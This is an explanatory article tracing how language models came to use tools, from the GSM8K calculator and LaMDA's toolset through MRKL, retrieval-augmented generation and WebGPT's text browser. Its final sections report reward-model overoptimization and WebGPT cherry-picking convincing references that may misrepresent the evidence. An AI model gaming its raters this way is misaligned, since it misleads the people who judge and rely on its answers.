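# How language models learned to use tools and became agents

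## What a language model does without tools

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Tool use means connecting such a model to outside programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser. Some of the text the model writes runs one of these programs, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Researchers at OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies and universities worked out the main methods between 2021 and 2023. Systems that build on those methods, called agents, now carry out long tasks in which the model chooses each step.

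The term "language model" therefore usually refers today to more than the network. In his 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert lists three parts: the trained network, the tools it can request, and a software loop that runs the requests and feeds back the results. He says tools were added because the network alone had limits that training could not remove.

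### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Peru is", the token "Lima" gets most of the probability, and words like "a" or "located" share the rest. An ordinary program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or so rounds.

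The probabilities come from training. Engineers feed the network a very large collection of text and have it predict, at every point, the token that comes next. If the network gave that token the probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p (with the natural logarithm): about 0.7 where p was one half, and 4.6 where p was one in a hundred. For a whole text the losses add up:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

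After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this sum. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The procedure favours probable statements, which are true only to the extent that the training text was accurate and said enough about the subject.

After training, a language model's weights are fixed. It predicts each token using only those weights and the context, which is the text it can see at that point. The context holds the user's question, any documents the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. *Augmented Language Models*, a 2023 survey from Meta by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, traces the main weaknesses of language models to this arrangement. Because the context has a maximum length, the weights must already contain any information the task requires that isn't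 in the context. Maximum context lengths have since grown a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the limit for that OpenAI model, released in September 2026, at one million tokens, or roughly 1,500 A4 pages.

### From language model to chat model

A newly trained language model may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Given "What is the boiling point of ethanol?", it may well continue with "What is the boiling point of methanol?", because lists of exam questions are common on the web. Researchers have several ways to get more useful responses from it.

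Few-shot prompting adapts a model to a task without changing its weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the context, followed by the case to be completed. After "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", the likely continuation is "maison", even though the prompt doesn't mention translation or French. Mialon and colleagues point out that long prompts require more computation and that the context can hold only a limited number of examples.

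Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. A hospital that wants discharge notes in plain language could fine-tune a model on a few thousand notes paired with rewrites. The model would then produce such rewrites without examples in the prompt.

Developers turn a language model into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's and the assistant answers the way the developers want. After this training, the most likely continuation of a question is an answer. The model is still continuing a single text, which the chat window displays as separate turns. The program running the model stops it when it produces the marker that ends the assistant's turn.

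Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the model might write sixteen attempts, and a program would check each final answer. For conversation, the score tends to come from people who compare two replies, or from a second model trained to predict their preferences.

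Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For example, if a model is asked how many eggs a baker has left after buying 4 boxes of 12 and using 31, it first writes "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 31 = 17" and then answers "17". Each written step becomes part of the context, so later predictions can build on it. Hard questions get more computation than easy ones because they take more steps.

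Researchers first got models to write out intermediate steps by using few-shot prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning. Mialon and colleagues list accuracy gains on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 17% to 54% for Google's PaLM and from about 20% to 63% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. They leave open whether the models were really reasoning or only producing extra context that made the right answer more probable. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that write long chains of thought without being prompted to.

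### Facts that the weights do not hold

Even a good chat model of this kind can only write text, which limits it in four ways. The first is that it lacks current information, such as today's exchange rate between the euro and the yen. Its training data ended some months ago, so its weights reflect only older rates. A number is still the likely continuation of the question, and the model may well give one without indicating that it is out of date. A newer model has a later cutoff but the same problem from its first day in use. Better models can write that they have no current figure, or give the last one they have along with its date. Even today's date is available to them only if somebody puts it in the context.

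Facts from before the cutoff are a different matter, because the weights may hold the answer. How often they do, and what the model writes when they don't, is something that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, and the models answer them without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Besides the share of correct answers the firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. "Guessing rate" is the plainer name. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

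incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

so it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The October figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for November from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Maker | Published | Guessing rate |
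| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

These guessing rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its facts wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 58% of the questions and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so its wrong answers made up a little under 5% of the whole test. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm reports a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which together imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore recalls more than Carbon does, but it also states something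 false more than three times as often. Which model is preferable depends on whether anyone checks the answers.

Language models have clearly become better at recalling facts without tools. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and that larger models tended to recall more. Guessing has changed less consistently. The guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly, according to figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September from the earlier version of the test. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than its predecessor. Google's guessing rate also rose between Argon and Carbon, even though accuracy rose by ten points.

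So how readily a model guesses seems to depend on its training, somewhat separately from how much it can recall. Artificial Analysis partly blames how most benchmarks are scored. They give credit for correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones, so guessing can only help a model's score.

### Data that nobody has shown the model

Suppose a sales manager asks a model which clients in Lyon have contracts that expire this quarter. The answer is in the company's own database, which was never part of any training data, so a more capable model would be no better able to answer.

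The manager can copy the client list into the context. A context of 1,500 pages can hold the list of quite a large company, and the model's answer can then be as accurate as the copy. The manager can supply the exchange rate in the same way. Longer contexts have made this second limit much less of a problem than it was in 2022, but a person still has to know which file matters, have permission to open it, and paste it again when it changes. Fine-tuning a model on the list is a poor substitute, because the model would learn the list as it stood on one day and might reveal clients' names to anyone who can question it.

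### Exact computation

A pocket calculator can multiply 48,317 by 90,264 at once and give the answer, 4,361,285,688. A language model that answers directly has to begin with the leading digits, which depend on carries from the digits to their right, and it has no place to work those out first. Early models did badly even at addition. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) reproduces figures showing that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error but was right on only 80% of three-digit sums, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums.

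This third limit has shrunk the most, mainly because of chain of thought. A model can do the multiplication above by writing out the partial products, as a schoolchild would, and current models can solve arithmetic problems that GPT-3 could not. The remaining problems are reliability and efficiency. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products. If the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, all 25 come out right 78% of the time; at 0.999, about 98%. Two twenty-digit numbers need 400 products, and even 0.999 per step gives only 67%. Better models can multiply longer numbers reliably, but they still use hundreds of tokens for something that a calculator does exactly with very little computation.

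Arithmetic may not be the main source of errors in everyday problems. In the GSM8K results that Mialon and colleagues collected, giving a calculator to models that already used chain of thought added between zero and four percentage points. The numbers in school problems are small, and most of the remaining errors must have had another cause, presumably choosing the wrong calculation.

### Words without effects

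If a user asks a chat model without tools to book a seat on Friday's flight from Madrid to Oslo, it can explain how to book, draft the passenger details and compare fare rules. It can also write a convincing confirmation with a reference number, but the airline will have no record of the booking. A person still has to book and pay on the airline's website.

Lambert gives an everyday example, a request to move downloaded papers into another folder and rename them by date. A model without tools cannot attempt this, because the task "requires acting on the world, not describing it". He contrasts it with asking who is president today, which the model can answer, though perhaps with outdated information.

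More training cannot remove this fourth limit. Claude Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model that led the overall ranking in November 2026, accepts text and images but outputs only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Text can have large consequences when people follow medical advice, send letters that a model drafted or run code that it wrote. But for this to happen, something has to read the output and act on it, and in a plain chat window that is always a person.

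## What a tool call is

A tool call is a piece of a model's output that a program executes instead of just displaying. The tool is the outside program that runs as a result. The harness is the software around the model that detects the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This automates work that a person could do by hand, such as copying a sum from a chat window into a calculator and pasting the answer back.

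### The four steps

Suppose a user asks for 48,317 × 90,264 and the model has a calculator.

1. The model writes a string that the harness can recognize as a call, such as `CALC(48317*90264)`.
2. The harness stops generating text at the closing bracket.
3. The harness passes the expression to the calculator, which computes 4361285688.
4. The harness adds this number to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

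The network needs no new parts. An ordinary program already picks each token and appends it to the text, so a harness only has to check the text for a pattern and sometimes append tokens from another source. The network processes the tool's result as more context. A wrong result enters the context the same way as a correct one, and the model may well continue from it.

The format of the string is a convention that the model learns from examples in its context or from fine-tuning. TALM (Google, 2022) and Toolformer (Meta, 2023) each used their own notation, and current systems mostly write calls in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

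### The GSM8K calculator

An early and very simple tool call appears as a side feature of a paper on another subject. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 7,500 of them, with written solutions. The models often got the arithmetic wrong, so the researchers added calculations in double angle brackets to the training solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The second line of the solution reads:

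`12*8 = <<12*8=96>>96 cookies`

During training, the model learned to write these brackets the same way it learned to write all other text. When the trained model solved a new problem, the harness checked its output for an opening bracket pair followed by an expression and an equals sign. When the model wrote `<<12*8=`, the harness used the programming language Python to evaluate `12*8` and wrote 96 in place of the tokens the model would have produced. The model then continued with the closing brackets and the word "cookies".

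If Python reported an error or took too long, the harness did nothing and the model filled in a number itself. The finished solution doesn't show whether a number came from Python or the model. A fine-tuned model and a program with fixed rules had produced the annotations, which were rarely wrong but often skipped lines that contained a calculation. Cobbe and colleagues later found small bugs in their calculator, which had lowered most of their results by less than one percentage point.

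The published sample solutions show that a calculator can't fix a misread result or a wrong input. In one problem, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per hundred books. The largest model divided 27,000 by 500, which gives the number of hundreds of books he can buy. The calculator returned 54.0, and the model then wrote "5400$ per book". In another solution, the model had correctly reached 5x = 100 but then wrote `x=<<25=25>>25`. The calculator received only the number 25, so it returned 25. Both final answers were wrong even though the calculator made no errors. That fits the small gains from calculators in the GSM8K results that Mialon and colleagues collected.

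Google researchers had connected a model to a calculator two years before. *Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) used BERT, a network that reads text but isn't built to write it. Asked how many more Chinese than European nationals live in Bangkok, the system scored a large set of possible operations on the numbers in a passage about the city. Diff(55893, 48341) scored highest, and a calculator returned 7552. On DROP, a test that requires this sort of reading, the system beat the previous best by 33 percentage points. It is a precursor of the tool call because the network picks the operation and a program carries it out. But the network selects from a fixed set of operations instead of writing a string, and the result becomes the final answer instead of going back to the network for use in a further step.

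### LaMDA's toolset

LaMDA, a family of chat models from Google with up to 137 billion weights, could use several tools and call them repeatedly. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, gave it a "toolset" made up of a calculator, a translator and a search system. The toolset takes a single string, which all three tools try to parse. The calculator turns "135+7721" into "7856", and the translator turns "hello in French" into "Bonjour". For "How old is Rafael Nadal?" the search system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35", and for other queries it can return snippets of web pages with their addresses. A tool that can't parse the string returns an empty list. The toolset then joins the outputs of the calculator, translator and search system, in that order. The model can therefore call a tool without naming it, by writing a string that the tool can parse.

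The first word of the model's output determines where the rest goes. "TS" sends it to the toolset, and "User" sends it to the person. In the paper's example about the tennis player Nadal, the model first drafts a reply without any tool, "He is 31 years old right now". The harness then runs the model again on the conversation and the draft, and the model writes "TS, Rafael Nadal's age". The harness sends the query to the toolset and adds the answer to the context, and the model's next output is "User, He is 35 years old right now". The model could also have started with "TS" again and sent another query, such as one about Nadal's favorite song.

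The model might never write "User", so the operators set a maximum number of queries. The maximum was four in a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is hardly possible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and got a museum's text about her late start as an artist. It then sent the same query again and got the next snippet from the same page. Neither snippet supported or contradicted the claim. The final reply replaced Miró with a fact from the second snippet, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and included a link.

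The model learned all this by imitating people. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked statements in conversations with LaMDA that needed checking. They looked these up using the same tools and text interface as the model, then rewrote the statements to match what they found. This produced 40,000 annotated turns from about 4,000 conversations. In another 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labeled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect, as training data for ranking candidates. The model always runs a second time on the draft, but it searches only if it writes a query, and no hand-written rule determines when it does.

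Thoppilan and colleagues measured the effect as "groundedness":

groundedness = responses whose claims about the world have support in authoritative sources / all responses that make claims about the world

Small talk doesn't count toward the groundedness score. Three crowdworkers judged each of 784 responses, and the majority decided. LaMDA scored 73.2%, and it gave a web address in 65% of the cases that called for one. More than a quarter of its factual responses therefore had no identifiable support, and people with access to the search system did much better. A grounded response can also be false, because its source can be wrong. The toolset accounts for only part of the 73.2%. Larger models scored higher even without it, and so did models fine-tuned only for quality and safety, although training with the toolset raised the score further.

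One conversation in the paper's appendix shows where the calls went wrong. LaMDA added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183 correctly. The user then asked how many apples are left if someone has 184,624 and gives 18,371 away. LaMDA answered 6, with a link to a homework website. The calculator could have subtracted the numbers to get 166,253, but it can't parse a word problem. The link suggests that the model had sent text that only the search system could parse.

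### Passing the right input to a tool

The MRKL paper, by Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs, had as its main technical subject how to turn a sentence into input for a calculator. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", is a design in which a neural network called the router sends each request to one of several modules called experts. An expert can be another neural network, a calculator, a currency converter or a company's database. Requests that fit none of them go to a general language model. Engineers can add an expert by retraining only the router, which takes little computation compared with retraining a large model. An expert's output can go to another expert or straight to the user, so the fourth step of a tool call doesn't always happen.

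Passing a sentence to another neural network is easy, but a calculator needs an operation and two numbers. "I lost one ball" and "I dropped one ball" both describe subtracting one, although neither contains a word like "minus". Karpas and colleagues tested how reliably a model can learn to extract the operation and numbers from text. They kept the 7 billion weights of a language model fixed and trained only ten artificial tokens placed in front of each question. A calculator did the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from a wrong operation or a wrong number in the call.

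In the first experiment, the AI21 model was trained only on one-digit problems, using 40 pairs of numbers in all. It then answered addition problems of up to nine digits without error. It did the same for multiplication, except at six digits, where it scored 98%. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got only 9% of five-digit sums right. GPT-3 had to work out the sum itself, while the AI21 model only had to copy the digits into the call. Copying gets little harder as numbers get longer, which is the main reason a calculator helps a language model.

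Copying stops being enough when the numbers appear as words. A model trained on questions like "How much is 58 plus 12" got only 15.6% right when the questions read "How much is twenty seven plus thirteen". Training on words carried over to digits almost perfectly, at 98.7%. Knowledge of one operation also carried over unevenly to the others, as the shares of correct answers show:

| Trained on | Tested on addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
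| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Multiplication | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Division | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Models trained on the other operations did badly at division, and the model trained on division did badly at subtraction and multiplication. These results are averages over three to five training runs, some of which differed enormously, so the exact numbers are unreliable. A model trained only on single operations did well on most combinations of two, but got 1% right on questions of the form "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?"

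Adding training examples of the missing kinds could close most of these gaps. On problems with a single operation, accuracy was about 99% or higher when the training examples covered the operation, the way of writing numbers and the phrasing. Phrasing usually mattered little, but models trained only on questions like "How much is 48 over 6?" averaged 73% on division problems phrased like "The ratio of 48 and 6 is". Covering every kind of example is easy for arithmetic, because a program can generate them from templates, but harder for tools whose possible inputs nobody can list.

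### Retrieval without a request

Some earlier systems gave language models access to outside documents without any tool call. The best known is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. A second network turns the user's question into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the question's vector with each passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means that the passage is probably relevant. The system retrieves the passages with the highest totals, usually five or ten, and gives each of them to a language model together with the question. It then combines the results:

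p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages, so an answer is likely if relevant passages make it likely. RAG, using a language model with 400 million weights, correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. T5, with 11 billion weights and no access to documents, correctly answered 34.5%.

RAG can also keep answers current as facts change. Lewis and colleagues asked a RAG system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 version, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the version and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% in one case and 4% in the other. Replacing the documents updated the system's answers without further training. Fixing outdated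 knowledge, the first of the four limits of a model without tools, therefore doesn't strictly require tool calls.

The retrieval part can even learn what to look for without anyone labeling the right documents. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had a model fill in missing words in sentences with the help of retrieved documents. Write x for the sentence, y for the missing words and z for a document. Training then changes the document's relevance score in proportion to

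r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x)

A document's score rises if it makes the right words more probable than the retrieved documents do on average, and falls if it makes them less probable. This works because the retriever and the language model are both neural networks, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in one affects the output of the other. It can't do that through a calculator or an airline's booking page, so developers have to teach tool calls by other means, such as examples or rewards for good outcomes.

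In both systems the user's input is the query, and the lookup runs every time, before the model writes anything, so the first step of a tool call is missing. Guu and colleagues added an empty "null document" to the retrieved ones for sentences that need no outside knowledge, but the search still takes place. A RAG chat system built this way would search Wikipedia even when the user types "thanks". It also can't use one result to write the next query. If someone asks where the architect of a certain opera house was born, the passage that names the architect may not give the birthplace, and the system can't search again. LaMDA's developers made the same distinction between their model and these predecessors, which they described as indexing and ranking sources instead of learning to use a separate tool.

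The name RAG now covers both arrangements. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts traditional RAG, which does a single fixed lookup, with "agentic" RAG, in which the model controls when, what and how to retrieve. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), the difference is who makes these decisions, not how many search rounds or tools are used. A model that decides when to search and writes a single query is therefore agentic, even though a pipeline that always runs five searches is not. Some weaknesses of retrieval remain. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) points out that an ordinary search tool returns passages without their surrounding context, and that when a search fails, the model can't easily tell whether the information is missing or the query was bad.

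### Borderline cases

Researchers have defined tools in different ways. In 2023, Mialon and colleagues defined a tool as an external module that a system typically calls "using a rule or a special token", and whose output enters the model's context. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program outside the language model. This definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires the model to generate the call and its input. Both definitions cover the GSM8K calculator and LaMDA's toolset.

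A tool can itself be a language model. For example, a chat model might send a contract to a second model that specializes in legal translation. This counts as a tool call under both definitions, since the second model runs outside the first, and Wang and colleagues note that a neural network can be behind the interface. They doubt that this is often useful, because a strong general model can usually translate or summarize as well as a specialist. But passing text from one model run to another isn't always a tool call. LaMDA's first draft goes into a second run of the model whatever the draft contains, so that step is a fixed part of the program.

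A calendar tool that returns today's date needs no input. Wang and colleagues give the similar example of `get_time()`, with nothing between the brackets. Calling it without input is still a tool call, because the model determines whether and when the program runs by writing the function's name. Many chat systems instead put the date at the top of every conversation. The same text reaches the context, but this isn't a tool call because the model didn't request it.

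Other tools return nothing, such as a function in the survey by Wang and colleagues that plays a song. The survey's definition of a tool includes this function because it doesn't require an output, whereas the definition from Mialon and colleagues expects an output in the model's context. A harness can add a short confirmation or error message to the context. Without one, the model can't tell whether the song is playing or the call failed.

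The two definitions differ on lookups that the harness makes without a call from the model. Suppose a phone company's support system finds the customer's account from the phone number and puts the last three bills into the context before the model writes its greeting. The database is a tool under Mialon and colleagues' definition, because a rule triggered the lookup and the output is in the context, but not under Wang and colleagues' later definition, because the model generated no call. Wang and colleagues apply their definition inconsistently, though, since they also describe retrieval-augmented generation in general as using a retriever tool.

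Applying the test to each call instead of each program removes the inconsistency. The same database query is a tool call when the model writes it and ordinary preparation when the harness runs it by rule. This narrower reading is also more useful for judging what a system might do. An engineer decides in advance which records a rule-based lookup will open, but when the model writes the queries, the records opened depend on its output, within any limits the harness enforces.

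## WebGPT and browsing as a series of actions

LaMDA could send several searches before it replied, but it could read only the snippets of web pages that the search system returned. A person looking something up chooses which result to open, how far down to read, which passage to keep and when to stop, and each choice depends on what the earlier ones turned up. WebGPT, which OpenAI introduced in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that learned to make these choices in a text-only browser. Each command it writes is an action, the text it gets back is an observation, and the full record of one attempt is a trajectory.

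### Earlier web agents

Agents that operate web pages are older than chat models. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents complete tasks on the internet with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Even a single search takes many such actions, because the agent has to move the pointer to the search box, click, and press a key for every letter. Imitation and reinforcement learning gave adequate results, but the paper concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). OpenAI later returned to the idea. A developer of its ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, said in an interview that the team had codenamed the part that operates a computer "World of Bits 2".

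In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) gave a chat system a real search engine instead. One network reads the conversation and writes a search query, Microsoft's Bing returns web pages, and a second network reads five of them along with the conversation and writes the reply. To train both networks, the researchers collected 9,633 conversations between two crowdworkers, one of whom could search the web. People who then chatted with the system marked 46.5% of its replies as knowledgeable and 5.3% as factually incorrect, compared with 38.6% and 7.1% for a similar model without search.

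This system writes one query per reply. In one published failure, it left the name of a music venue out of its query and could not search again to correct the mistake. The crowdworkers seldom needed a second query themselves. They averaged 1.19 queries on turns where they searched, so casual conversation offers little practice in searching step by step.

### A browser made of text

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, chose questions that take longer to research. Most came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on the website Reddit where people ask for simple explanations of anything from gravity to swear words. The harness turns each web page into plain text, with numbered links and with short descriptions in place of images. The model responds with one of these commands:

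| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `Search` and a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| `Clicked on link` and a number | Opens the linked page |
| `Find in page:` and some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| `Quote:` and some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| `Scrolled down` or `Scrolled up`, with 1, 2 or 3 | Scrolls that many times |
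| `Top` | Returns to the top of the page |
| `Back` | Returns to the previous page |
| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and moves on to writing the answer |
| `End: Nonsense` or `End: Controversial` | Stops without an answer |

After every command, the harness runs the model on a fresh context. A session with dozens of pages would have been far too long for GPT-3, so the context holds only a summary of the browser's state: the question, the visible part of the current page, a record of past actions and a few other details. This summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps. Browsing lasts at most 100 actions and stops earlier if the saved references reach a maximum length.

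Any text other than a command counts as an invalid action, which uses up one of the model's 100 actions and has no other effect. The model therefore has no place to write out its reasoning between commands. The ReAct method added one a year later.

Suppose the question is why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. An invented run might go as follows (the past tense in some commands is WebGPT's own):

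1. `Search why does bread go stale in the fridge` brings up a page of results.
2. `Clicked on link 3` opens an article about baking.
3. `Find in page: fridge` jumps to a paragraph on how the starch in bread slowly turns back into crystals, a process called retrogradation.
4. `Quote: Starch molecules line up again as bread cools` saves that sentence, with the title and domain name of the page.
5. `Search starch retrogradation temperature` brings up new results.
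6. `Clicked on link 1` opens the notes for a lecture on food science.
7. `Scrolled down 2` reaches a section on storage.
8. `Quote: Retrogradation is fastest a few degrees above freezing` saves a second passage.
9. `End: Answer` ends the browsing.

The harness now gives the model a final context containing only the question and the two quotes, and the model writes a paragraph with numbered references to the quotes. This context doesn't include the lecture notes, so the model can't check anything in them that it didn't quote.

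The fifth command depends on the third. The question didn't contain the word "retrogradation", and the model could search for it only after opening a suitable article and finding the right paragraph. Mistakes also affect later commands. If the third link had led to a page of cooking myths, the second search would have been based on those.

### Training on demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 had not learned the format of the browser's commands, and no rule can mark each command as right or wrong, since many routes lead to a good answer. Nakano and colleagues therefore collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which a contractor used the browser to answer a question, and 21,548 comparisons, in which a contractor judged which of two answers to the same question was better. At about 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison, that is roughly 5,100 hours of work. Five people produced about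 half of the data.

The first training method, behavior cloning, fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations. At each step, the model gets the summary of the browser's state and learns to predict the command the person chose, using the usual next-token prediction loss. This teaches the model to use the browser, but it also trains the model to favour the command a person would probably have written, whether or not that command leads to a better answer.

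The comparisons served to train a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer with its references and puts out a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability P that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises P for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training lowers −log P for the answer that the person preferred, and a tie counts as half a preference for each answer. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed only 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy.

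In the third method, reinforcement learning, the cloned model browses and answers, and the reward model supplies the score. A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. If training pushes too hard against it, the model drifts towards answers that score well but that people don't like, a problem known as overoptimization. Nakano and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for every token on which the model departed from its cloned version:

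total reward = r(answer) − 0.02 × Σ log [p(token) / p_cloned(token)]

The sum includes all the tokens the model wrote. After each browsing attempt, the model also wrote 15 more answers from the same references. This made training about twice as efficient, because the score depended slightly more on the answer than on the much longer browsing phase.

Rejection sampling, the fourth method, doesn't change the model's weights. The cloned model makes 64 complete attempts at a question, the reward model scores all the answers, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is easy to set up, but each answer takes about 64 times as much computation as a single attempt.

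### Results

The best WebGPT system used the largest version of GPT-3 and combined behavior cloning with rejection sampling among 64 answers. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues note that imitation alone would not normally exceed 50%, so they attribute the excess to the comparisons. The test was uneven in one respect, though, because the model's answer was the best of 64 attempts and the person made only one.

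People preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For an earlier system by other researchers, which used much less computation, the figure was 23%. Nakano and colleagues removed all references from WebGPT's answers for this test and hired new contractors, who got only brief instructions. The researchers consider the result less meaningful than the 56%, because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies, and people who post there want an original, simple explanation more than a summary of what is on the web.

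The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite popular misconceptions. It answered truthfully 75% of the time, and 54% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The other truthful answers were uninformative, as "I have no comment" would be. Every WebGPT model scored higher than every version of GPT-3 on both measures, but lower than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

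The effect of browsing on factual recall is easiest to see in an appendix on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. After fine-tuning on 256 of the questions, GPT-3 got 58.7% right. When it could also read the output of a WebGPT model trained by behavior cloning, without rejection sampling, it got 69.5% right.

### Why choosing beat further training

Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning used the same reward model, but rejection sampling improved the answers far more. People preferred its answers to those of the plain cloned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. These preferences correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, so if that trend holds over that many doublings, choosing among 64 answers was worth more than five of them.

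Nakano and colleagues give several possible reasons why rejection sampling worked better than reinforcement learning. Making 64 attempts uses more computation. The web is also unpredictable, and one of the 64 attempts may open an excellent page whose value becomes clear only afterwards. The reward model was trained mainly on answers by cloned models, with and without rejection sampling, which may have made its scores less reliable for the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces. Finally, reinforcement learning requires careful tuning of many settings, while rejection sampling does not.

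Combining reinforcement learning with rejection sampling helped little more than rejection sampling alone. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, leaving less to choose from. Another is that both methods may exploit the same errors in the reward model. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately. They also mention that tuning the cloned model better had closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement-learning model, so the 58% depends partly on how strong the baseline was.

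### Well-referenced mistakes

WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". One version of GPT-3 avoided such errors by answering "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions, but WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. Nakano and colleagues suspect that it chose sources badly here because its training data contained few questions built around misconceptions.

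A deeper problem is that the contractors judged answers using references the model had picked. They checked whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, and didn't research the facts themselves. This made the task manageable, but it also rewards a model for picking passages that raters find convincing, even when those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. OpenAI reported already seeing signs of this when it announced WebGPT. Even without cherry-picking, a list of references can make an answer look more broadly sourced than it is. In a randomly chosen example, on why some words are "bad", the answer came with five quotes from three websites but cited only two of the quotes, both from the same page of a radio station's website.

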